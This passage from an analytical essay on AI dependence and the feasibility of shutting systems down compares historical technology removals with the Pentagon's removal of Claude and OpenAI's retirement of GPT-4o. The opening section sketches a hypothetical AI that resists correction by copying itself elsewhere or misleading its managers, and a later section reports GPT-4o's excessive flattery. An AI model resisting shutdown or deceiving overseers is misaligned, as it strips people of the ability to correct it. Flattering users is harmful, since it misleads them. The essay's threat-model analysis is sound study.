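| Effect of a trial shutdown | Engineers find the missing skills and hidden connections | The system may comply in the trial and resist later |
| What makes a stop easier | Fallback capacity, alternatives, compensation | Limits on the system's access, and training that removes the disposition to resist |

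The main difference between switching costs and a resisting AI is that the AI can plan against the people trying to correct it. If a hospital needs two years and ten million dollars to restore manual scheduling, its managers can raise the money, start with one department and learn from what goes wrong. The project may cost more than they expected, but starting it won't drive up the cost. A resisting AI might use those two years to copy itself elsewhere or to mislead the managers about their progress, and a method that worked against it once might not work again.

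This contrast is overstated in one respect, because the people who profit from a system do plan. A supplier that expects customers to leave can deliberately raise *S* by making its data hard to export, offering discounts for long contracts, or lobbying against the regulator who wants the change. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that people sometimes deliberately make a political arrangement hard to change so that later governments will keep it. An industry could seek laws of that kind for AI. Where vested interests are strong, dependence therefore has some of the adaptability that makes resistance dangerous.

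Even so, a human lobby is easier to manage than a capable AI system that resists. Its members work at human speed, disagree with one another, and will often accept compensation. They would also die in a catastrophe. An owner may fight for years to keep profiting from a system that slowly harms strangers, but has no reason to defend one that is visibly about to kill its owner. An AI system with its own goals might not share this interest in preventing a catastrophe.

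### How a finite cost could still end in catastrophe

If people can see that a system threatens their survival, stopping it should be worth any finite cost. In the worked example, a harm of 43 a year is enough to justify a stop even after fallback capacity has decayed, and the end of civilization would be far more harmful. Dependence can therefore replace AI resistance in the argument for catastrophic risk only if the harm stays hidden or comes late, if people fail to coordinate, or if the population could not survive the stop.

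People act on the harm they can see, so they may keep a system running when its harm is hidden or appears late. Suppose the system does 100 of harm a year after fallback capacity has decayed, but only 30 of it is visible. Stopping would bring a net gain of 580, but people carry on because the visible figures show a net loss of 120. Hidden harm can be dangerous even without dependence, because people also keep running systems they could easily do without, as long as they seem to work.

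Dependence matters most after a warning arrives. If rebuilding the fallback takes eight years and the harm becomes irreversible in three, people may be willing to switch and still be too late. The stopping condition misses this danger because it assumes that people can switch as soon as they decide to. Of the routes from dependence to catastrophe, this one requires the fewest unusual assumptions. It can happen without anyone acting maliciously or irrationally, if the warning comes after the last date on which people could have started rebuilding in time.

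No one can tax governments the way governments tax firms, so the ten-firm coordination problem is most dangerous among states. A larger threat partly solves it. Once the total harm exceeds 260 a year, each of the ten gains by stopping even if the others continue, because its own share of the damage it causes exceeds the benefit it gives up. This threshold rises in proportion to the number of parties, reaching 26,000 for a thousand equal parties. A few large states facing a common danger are therefore much more likely to act than thousands of small users.

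That calculation assumes that each party that stops removes part of the danger. If a single remaining system is enough to cause the disaster, stopping alone achieves nothing, and a state might keep its AI because it expects others to keep theirs. But if all the others have stopped, the last holdout has a strong reason to stop too, because its decision determines whether the disaster happens. The parties therefore mostly need confidence in one another, which inspection can provide if the systems are large enough to find. They can still fail to stop if they disagree about whether the danger is real.

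The argument that survival outweighs any finite cost of stopping AI applies only if people would survive the stop. If AI ran the water supply, the power grid and food distribution, and nobody else could, a sudden shutdown might kill much of the population, as Kaczynski supposed. But few faults would require people to stop everything at once. They could shut down only the harmful part, replace it with another model, or withdraw over several years while they trained staff, and any of these would kill far fewer people than an overnight stop. Dependence would be fatal in this way only if the fault were present in the systems people cannot live without and in every available replacement, and did its damage before a gradual withdrawal could finish.

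## Historical attempts to remove entrenched technologies

No country has yet tried to remove AI from its whole economy. The closest evidence on what that would cost and how long it would take comes from other technologies that people relied on and then decided to remove, such as an interest-rate benchmark, Chinese-made equipment in American phone networks, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and fossil fuels. None of these could resist removal, so the delays came from dependence, vested interests or practical difficulty.

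### The LIBOR benchmark

For decades banks used the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) to set interest rates on much of the world's lending. Every working day a panel of large banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow from one another, and an administrator averaged the answers after discarding the highest and lowest. A company might pay LIBOR plus 2 percent on a loan. Mortgages also used the rate, as did derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on some other price. Contracts that referred to LIBOR had a combined face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars.

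In June 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about $450 million for submitting false figures, some to help its own traders and some to make the bank look healthier than it was. Even with honest reporting, much of what the panel submitted would have been guesswork, because banks seldom borrowed from one another in this way after the financial crisis of 2008.

Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. In 2017 its supervisor, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced that after the end of 2021 it would stop pressing banks to contribute to the rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not begin publishing the main dollar substitute, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), until April 2018. It calculates SOFR from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds.

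The panels in other currencies ended in 2021 as planned, but the panel for the main dollar rates ran until 30 June 2023. Even then, many old contracts had no workable instructions for what to do without LIBOR, so the FCA required the administrator to keep publishing three of the dollar rates in a "synthetic" form. *Synthetic US dollar LIBOR to cease in September 2024* (Baxter-Derrington) describes this form as a SOFR-based rate plus a fixed adjustment. Contracts that called for LIBOR used the synthetic rate, so nobody had to amend them.

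Other contracts changed in bulk. According to the FCA's *US dollar LIBOR panel has now ceased*, all the major clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, had converted their dollar LIBOR contracts by the time the panel ended. Most other derivatives switched under standard wording that firms had adopted through an industry protocol. By signing the protocol once, a firm changed its contracts with every other firm that had signed.

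The FCA also banned new uses of the synthetic dollar rate and warned that it would not keep the rate going for the convenience of firms that could have switched but had not (The TRADE, *FCA confirms no chance of further Libor extension as September deadline approaches*, 2024). The FCA's *Remaining synthetic US dollar LIBOR settings* (2024) set the last publication for 30 September 2024, twelve years after the Barclays fine. Thousands of firms bore the cost, largely in lawyers' and programmers' time, so it does not appear in any single public budget.

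Little of LIBOR remained, but a replacement could have had the same fault. Some lenders preferred "credit-sensitive" rates, which track what banks pay to borrow without collateral, as LIBOR was supposed to. The regulator repeated that it did not want firms to move to these rates, in a notice that a trade association reposted as FISD's *FCA Update*. Without that pressure, a bank could have left LIBOR on time and adopted a benchmark that also relied on a thin market.

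### Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, decided in November 2019 to bar carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. US officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy on networks or disrupt them. In March 2020 Congress set up a program to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing it. The country as a whole did not depend heavily on the equipment, because the largest carriers used little of it. But to remove it, a rural company that had built its whole network from it had to build another network while keeping customers connected to the old one.

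The official cost figures changed a lot. The 2020 figures come from the FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2021), the February 2022 figure from a senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2022), and the others from the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

| Date | Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $1.84 billion | Carriers' first estimates |
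| December 2020 | $1.9 billion | Money Congress provided |
| February 2022 | $5.6 billion | Carriers' requests |
| July 2022 | $4.98 billion | Costs the FCC approved |
| May 2026 | $1.49 billion | Claims approved for payment so far |

The approved cost was 2.7 times the first estimate, though not all of the increase was due to bad forecasting. The Benton Institute's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel's Update on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2022) gives the FCC's three explanations. Congress had let more companies into the program by raising the customer limit from 2 million to 10 million. The first estimates had left out some costs that the law covered. And prices had risen, partly because every carrier had to finish within the same year. The last explanation matters for AI because a deadline that makes everyone switch at once also makes them compete for the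 same engineers and parts.

Congress took more than two years to close the funding gap. Until then, the FCC could pay carriers only 39.5 percent of their approved costs. In May 2024, the FCC (2024) told Congress that the shortfall endangered national security, small businesses and the reliability of the networks. The government had identified the danger and ordered the equipment removed, but much of it kept running because the program was about $3 billion short. Congress authorized a loan in December 2024. The FCC (2026) repaid it in September 2026, helped by a radio spectrum auction that raised $3.57 billion.

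Full funding reached most carriers in May 2025, with a new deadline one year later. By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified complete removal for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 percent, more than six years after the first order. About 35 percent of the carriers still reporting had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Smaller numbers lacked workers or permits, or had lost time to weather. Approved claims then totaled less than Congress's original $1.9 billion. Claims lag behind the work, and carriers that expect to recover only 40 percent of their costs will put off starting, but money was clearly not the only constraint.

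The delays have mundane causes. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) describes a carrier in northern Wisconsin with five towers left, on structures where only crews certified by the owner may work. The crew it had booked withdrew. Another company, NfinityLink, received core network equipment that did not support the necessary protocols, then received defective power supplies, and then suffered a ransomware attack. Its new supplier may need up to twelve months because data-center construction has absorbed the available stock. NfinityLink now has until March 2027, while the deadline for most of the others was 8 November 2026.

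Removing equipment from a network also doesn't guarantee that it is destroyed. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that one provider could not confirm it had properly destroyed the equipment it removed, and paid $11,000 to settle the probe.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded foam, cleaned electronics and put out fires. They rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Every country has ratified it, and it now regulates nearly 100 chemicals, according to UN News (2023).

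Countries phased out CFCs by agreement under the Montreal Protocol, without a world regulator to order it. Members committed to cuts by set dates and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by 1998. Members tightened it as the science and the substitutes improved, and rich countries ended CFC production at the start of 1996, apart from small exemptions. Developing countries had until 2010 and received help converting their factories from a fund into which rich countries have paid more than $4 billion. That figure excludes other costs to consumers and manufacturers.

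In 1987, substitutes for CFCs existed for only some uses. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter. These companies had the laboratories to develop alternatives and could expect to sell them once the law took cheaper CFCs off the market. The industry therefore had a reason to accept the Montreal Protocol, even though it had disputed the science for a decade.

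The phase-out of ozone-depleting substances worked. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C* reports that nearly 99 percent of the banned substances have been phased out. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. The Antarctic ozone deficit peaked that year at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026).

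The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than the chemicals were phased out, because they stay in the atmosphere for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that ozone over the Antarctic will return to its 1980 level in about 2066, nearly eighty years after the treaty. If the harm had been fatal at the level it reached in 2000, the phase-out would have succeeded too late.

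Two gaps remained. One was that hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier chemicals, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016, in the treaty's Kigali Amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the phase-down will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The other gap was an exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators judged these emissions too small to regulate, assuming that only 0.5 percent of the material would escape and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the leakage at about 3.6 percent of production. Use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 (same study, quoted in Down To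 Earth's *Repair delayed*, 2026). The resulting setback is tolerable. If nothing changes, Reimann and colleagues expect the ozone layer outside the tropics and the poles to recover about seven years later than it otherwise would.

### Fossil fuels

Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) extended the idea of technological lock-in from individual products to the whole energy system. Unruh argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had developed together into what he called a techno-institutional complex, in which each part gives people reasons to keep the others. In the United States, for example, fuel taxes paid for highways, highways encouraged driving, and driving brought in more fuel tax, while suburbs, repair shops and driving habits formed around the highways. Unruh concluded that such a complex can hold back cleaner technologies even when they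 have clear economic advantages.

The record since then largely supports this. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but coal, oil and gas still supply about 80 percent of the world's energy, according to the International Energy Agency, roughly the same share as for decades. That figure overstates how much energy has to be replaced, because it includes heat that engines and power stations waste and that electric replacements would not need. In electricity generation, where solar and wind are now often the cheapest new sources, the fossil share is below 60 percent and falling. Steelmaking and long-distance flight have no cheap, widely available substitute for fossil fuels.

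Nobody has the authority to set an end date for fossil fuels. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Governments agreed in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels but set no deadline for stopping. The world invests roughly $2 trillion a year in clean energy, grids and efficiency, but much of that meets growing demand rather than replacing fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of the 1.5°C warming limit "inevitable" after decades of insufficient action.

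This case fits the dependence argument best of the four. People can see the harm and most governments say they want to stop it, but the technology stays in use because stopping quickly would be ruinous and every country would prefer others to go first. Still, dependence has slowed correction without blocking it altogether.

### Substitutes, deadlines and producers

The cases only partly support three seemingly obvious conditions for success: a ready substitute, a single authority with a deadline, and few enough producers to control.

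| | LIBOR | Huawei and ZTE | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute at the time of the order | Published within a year | On the market, but slow to arrive | For some uses | Good for electricity, poor for some industries |
| Who set the deadline | UK regulator | Congress and the FCC | Treaty members, jointly | Nobody |
| Producers | One administrator and a panel of banks | Two foreign companies | A few large chemical companies | Many companies and states |
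| Who did most of the work | Clearing houses, banks, lawyers | Small carriers, tower by tower | Manufacturers | Nearly everyone |
| Result | Dollar panel closed six years after the 2017 announcement | 42 percent of applications complete after six and a half years | CFC production ended in eight years in rich countries, 23 elsewhere | Still about 80 percent of energy |

A ready substitute matters less than one might expect. Huawei's competitors were already selling equivalent equipment in 2019, yet the removal of Huawei's equipment is still unfinished. For LIBOR and many uses of CFCs, the decision to stop came first, and people then developed substitutes because they knew they would need them. A government might similarly order an AI industry to produce a model without some dangerous fault. But that works only if engineers know how to build one, and their problem is much less well defined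 than that of chemists looking for a new refrigerant.

A single authority isn't necessary either, since the Montreal Protocol did without one. The three removals that got furthest all had legally binding deadlines. These slipped by eighteen months for the main dollar LIBOR rates and by at least six months for most of the carriers that missed the May 2026 Huawei deadline, but they gave firms a reason to prepare. The FCA had an unusual advantage over the FCC because the old rate ceased to exist when the panel stopped, whereas a Huawei radio keeps working after its deadline. Similarly, a developer can shut off an AI model that customers reach only through its servers, but copies they have downloaded would keep working.

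Having few producers probably helped in the ozone case, but mainly because the producers could make money from the substitutes. Huawei and ZTE were only two companies, with little influence in Congress, but their small number did not help remove their equipment from towers in Wisconsin. Oil companies and oil-exporting states have a great deal to lose and no comparable advantage in selling solar power. The ozone case is mildly encouraging for AI, since a developer forced to withdraw one model can usually sell another.

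The Huawei program suggests a fourth condition, the number of separate places where the work has to be done. Parties could change thousands of LIBOR contracts by signing a protocol, while a carrier needs a crew, a permit and suitable weather for each tower. It also matters who pays. The FCC's estimate of the one-off cost (*S* in the previous section's stopping condition) was far too low, and both the funding and the work were late.

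Four cases are too few to separate these influences, however. Fossil fuels had the weakest authority, the least complete substitutes and the most scattered producers, but society also depended on them by far the most. Any one of these factors might explain the poor result. At most, the comparison shows that none of the three conditions guarantees quick removal.

The durations of these removals may be more useful than the explanations. Closing the dollar panel took six years from the announcement, even with a capable regulator, a cooperative industry and a substitute that was only another number. If an AI system did irreversible harm within a year or two of the first clear warning, a removal at that speed would come too late. But nobody treated LIBOR as an emergency, and a government that feared for its population's survival would surely move faster than one worried about loan contracts. It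 could also stop the dependence from growing almost at once, which is much easier than undoing it. The FCA banned new uses of synthetic dollar LIBOR on the day after the panel closed, and American subsidies for Huawei equipment ended years before the equipment left the networks.

### Limits of the comparison

People remember these four cases because of how they turned out, so their success rate is almost no evidence about the odds for AI. A fairer test would be to list all the technologies known to be harmful at some date, say 1980, and follow each one. Leaded gasoline would count as another slow success. Asbestos would fall in between, because many countries have banned it but left much of it in their buildings.

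The successful cases were also replacements. Countries protected the ozone layer without giving up refrigeration, and rural Americans kept their phone service. None of the cases shows what happens when a society gives up a technology and has to manage with what it had before, which is when fallback capacity matters most. The BlackBerry patent case, in which a US court nearly ordered most of an email service to shut down, comes closer to that situation. The cases are a better guide to replacing one AI system with another, which the US military's attempt to remove an AI model from its systems tests directly.

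The main reason to take limited comfort from these cases is that, at every stage, there were lawyers, engineers and officials whose competence did not depend on the technology they were removing. Chemists replaced refrigerants using their own expertise, and bankers could understand LIBOR's flaws without relying on LIBOR. When NfinityLink's new equipment turned out to be incompatible, somebody at the company could tell, and could look for another supplier. If AI systems had been designing the network, diagnosing its faults and managing its suppliers for twenty years, the company might first have had to find someone who knew how the network worked.

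## Two attempts to withdraw AI models in use

Two organizations have withdrawn AI models that many people relied on. In 2026 the US military removed Anthropic's model Claude from its classified networks. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in August 2025, restored it within days and retired it from ChatGPT the following February. Military staff and contractors opposed the first withdrawal, and customers opposed the second. Nobody has reported that either model did anything to stay in use. Both organizations replaced the old model with other AI models, so these cases are only weak evidence about shutting down AI without replacing it.

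### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A contract worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025. Military staff used Claude to search large datasets, analyze intelligence, write software and help plan operations. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that it worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent and had no connection to weapons. Even so, Claude looked hard to replace before anyone had ordered its removal. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official conceding in February that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government uses.

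The removal grew out of a contract dispute, not a malfunction. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and held that the law and the military, not a supplier, should set the limits. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Donald Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already in military platforms.

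On March 5 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The designation also covered military contractors. Anthropic sued, but the courts never required the military to keep Claude. A judge who ruled against the designation in August still left the Pentagon free to drop the product (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court ruled in the Pentagon's favor (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

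Progress was slow at first. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products the Pentagon was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI on June 8.

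On September 10, two weeks after the six months ended, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying the rest would follow by the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, gives the same figure specifically for classified AI work.

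In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had originally planned to finish by the end of August, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report. 정 puts the delay at about two months, but those dates are just over one month apart. The removal took a little more than seven months.

### Two accounts of the Maven system

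Officials and the BBC's sources give conflicting impressions of when the military's most important use of Claude ended. Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir, analyzes intelligence and helps with targeting. Michael said on September 10 that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the BBC's report, says several sources described Claude as still in use in early October. They said the military was using it to sort and analyze intelligence, including for operations against Iran, and Maven does that kind of work.

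Both accounts could be true. Maven's main functions might have moved to a new model while a few older workflows still used Claude, or the October use might have been in a different intelligence system. It's also possible that one side's account was slightly misleading. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the removal look easy, while the BBC's sources were anonymous and may have opposed it. The disagreement affects how one interprets the seven months. On Michael's account, the military moved its most important system early and spent the rest of the time on what remained. If the BBC's sources meant Maven, the hardest part came last, and the 90 percent figure made the removal look closer to completion than it was.

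The Pentagon may not have known at the start how much it had to remove. It had to order its contractors, including major defense firms, to assess their reliance on Anthropic's products and report back. Sienicki and Sienicki put the ability to locate a process first among the things an organization needs to intervene in it. Although the process here was a commercial product with a known supplier, the Pentagon still had to find every use of it.

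### The model was the easy part to replace

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models on a classified network was simple, and the magazine said it took minutes. Almost all of the time and effort went into getting approval for the new model, rebuilding what staff and contractors had built around the old one, and retraining the people who used it.

Approving replacements looked like the worst obstacle. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor that had helped the military adopt AI chatbots, predicted in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took about half that time. One reason may be that some replacements had a head start, since xAI had won approval for classified use in the same week as Trump's order, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government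 from using Anthropic* (2026). Officials also rushed the migration and may have shortened the usual reviews. If they did, they saved time by taking on a risk that nobody has measured.

The forecast was too high, whereas carriers' first estimates of the cost of replacing Huawei equipment were far too low. Outsiders therefore can't assume that switching costs will be higher than predicted. The people best able to estimate them usually built or sold the existing arrangement, and some would rather keep it. However, Saunders also warned of expense and lost productivity, and the quick finish doesn't show that those warnings were wrong.

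The rebuilding was more specific to Claude. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it relied on prompts and workflows that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and then rebuild parts of the software. Pentagon developers had also made AI agents to sift through large amounts of data, which they would lose by moving to another company's agents. One technologist said some staff were putting off the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. Those workflows would also have to be replaced later, so the amount of work needed to switch was still growing after the order to do so.

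It is harder to say when users have been retrained. People who have used one model for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers to check. Kahn worried that staff would at first keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Those who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. Replacing a model therefore falls between fitting a different keyboard and retraining the typists, because the new model used the same networks but its users had to change their habits.

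In some cases military staff went back to doing the work themselves. An official told Reuters that they were querying large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, where they had previously asked Claude. The official called the shift wasteful, but not impossible. Claude had been on classified networks for less than a year and a half when the order came, which is too short a time to test whether skills fade once a machine takes over. The people doing this work had presumably learned to do it before Claude arrived.

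### Staff who expected the order to be reversed

Many of the people who had to carry out the removal disliked it. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff at the Pentagon hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Several people thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and the contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Some staff were slow to comply. One official said others complied because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

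The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving to a rival quickly and unwinding their use of Claude in a way that made it easy to return. Going slowly and making it easy to return were both reasonable because the order might not last. By contrast, firms prepared for the end of LIBOR because they believed the regulator's end date. People who expect a government to change its mind have good reason not to spend money on complying, and their lack of preparation makes it more likely that the government will have to extend the deadline.

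Firms dropped Claude much faster where the penalty for keeping it was clear. Within days of the ban, ten defense start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and begun replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They depended on large military contracts and read the requirements strictly. They probably also had less built around the model than Maven did, so lighter dependence may explain their speed as much as stronger incentives do.

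The government declared Anthropic a danger to national security but went on using its product in a war. It seems most likely that officials never thought the model itself was dangerous, since their complaint was about who set the terms of use. A military that suspected its software of corrupting target lists would hardly have allowed six more months of use. A less plausible explanation is dependence of the kind Barrett and colleagues describe, where controllers recognize that they should take a system offline but can't face the disruption. The seven months therefore show how long an orderly replacement takes when the old model still works well. An emergency removal could be much faster but more disruptive.

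### The lesson about relying on one model

Michael told reporters the mistake was "that the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", which would have hurt the military even without the dispute with Anthropic if that model had fallen behind its rivals. His remedy was to use several models. He also said that the transition had gone well, and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own policy, but his account is still useful to compare with that of staff who had said in the spring that nothing else was as good as Claude. The alternatives improved over six months, and some of the preference for Claude had probably been familiarity.

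The Pentagon had depended on Anthropic alone for classified work, but by the end of the dispute it had contracts for such work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Using several suppliers is close to what Collingridge recommended, and it should make it easier to remove a single model next time. It helps much less with a fault that all the models share, and it gives more companies a stake in the military's continued use of AI.

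Some officials were meanwhile trying to increase the use of AI. One told Vincent about an order that the official's own team run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, so that staff would learn a new skill. An office with that rule becomes harder to run without AI, whichever company supplies the model.

The replacement may not even have removed everything the Pentagon objected to. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. 吳 reports that critics consider these limits looser than Anthropic's. They are also closer to the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses. Still, the replacement came with some version of the restriction that had started the dispute. Employees and customers had put similar pressure on both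 companies. In Critch's production web, too, replacing one firm leaves the pressures on its successor unchanged, though in this case the pressures happened to favor caution.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people enjoyed its warm, chatty manner, but it was also known to take this too far. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable.

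On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

OpenAI tried again on January 29, 2026, when it gave about two weeks' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model earlier because some paying subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming and preferred the model's style and warmth. Since then, it had given newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

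| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 7, 2025 | February 13, 2026 |
| Notice | Hardly any | About two weeks |
| Successor | GPT-5, new that day | GPT-5.2, adjusted after complaints about GPT-5 |
| Use of GPT-4o beforehand | Default model | Chosen by 0.1 percent of users a day |
| Posts under #keep4o | A sharp peak | The highest level in eight months |
| Outcome | Restored within days | Remained retired from ChatGPT |

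The second protest was larger but failed. Wu counted posts from August 2025 to the end of March 2026 and found the most activity around the February retirement, so the volume of protest doesn't explain why OpenAI gave way in August but not in February. The second protest more likely failed because OpenAI had by February moved nearly everyone to other models and built some of what people missed into the successors. It had reduced the dependence before removing the model, which is the better order given the economics of switching.

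The 0.1 percent figure measures how many people chose the model, not how much they cared about it, and 0.1 percent of every hundred million daily users is still 100,000 people. The figure also partly reflects OpenAI's own decisions, because most people use whatever model a service gives them. A company can therefore shrink a model's following by changing the default, without persuading anyone. This control over defaults is a strong means of correction if the developer wants to withdraw a model, but it can just as strongly entrench a model the developer wants to keep.

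The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI kept offering an older version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, through the programming interface that lets other companies' software use its models. That version was still available in August 2026, although on February 17 OpenAI had removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT.

### What the Keep4o studies found

Two studies examined what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13 percent expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, such as having built the model into one's work. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment, and 6 percent expressed both.

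The 13 percent figure probably overstates practical dependence. Most of it comes from the theme of personal relevance, meaning feeling understood, respected and validated by the model. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 percent, mentioned productivity or automating tasks. The attachment figure may be too low, because the study's totals seem to leave out the most common theme, treating the model as more than a tool, which appeared in 33 percent of posts. In this sample, far more people missed a companion than couldn't get their work done.

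Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private complaints into political ones. Software scored each post's wording about lost choice from 0 (none) to 3 (coercion, such as "forced" or "dictated"), and separately searched for the language of rights and the language of grief. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9 percent of those that did not. The two groups showed no clear difference in grief language. The difference in rights language came almost entirely from posts that described coercion, 52 percent of which used it. Posts that described lost choice more mildly used it 15 percent of the time, about the same as posts that did not mention lost choice.

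If this is right, an abrupt withdrawal creates opposition that a gentler one would avoid, which fits the different outcomes of August and February. But only 31 posts were in the coercion group. The word lists also overlap, since "removed without consent" counts as coercion and "consent" counts as rights language, so some of the association may come from how Lai measured it. And people who were already angry about their rights might choose harsher words for the withdrawal, which would reverse the proposed cause and effect.

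The sample is also narrow. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28 percent of them. Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent said nothing else was equivalent. Only 11 percent mentioned personalized help with work, study or daily life, or a history of working together. Posts could give two reasons, so these shares overlap. As in Lai's study, the protesters' dependence was mostly emotional.

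Wu classified the posts with an AI model, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. So far, only the classifications of people's reasons have been checked for reliability, and five AI models and one human reader showed moderate to good agreement on 200 posts. The classifications of people's demands have not had a comparable check, so they are less certain. A more basic limit is that both studies cover only people who posted under a protest hashtag. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for office work and was mildly irritated by the switch to GPT-5 would probably not appear in either.

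### Attachment as a source of entrenchment

Attachment differs from the other kinds of dependence because a better product doesn't necessarily relieve it. A company that relies on a model for its accounts will accept any replacement that does the accounts. But some GPT-4o users had given the model a name and thought of it as a particular individual. One wrote of a companion called Rui that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai argues that because such people believed their companion existed only in that model, they had no alternative to switch to and could only protest. Attachment doesn't always tie people to one model, though. When another company closed its companion app, Soulmate, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

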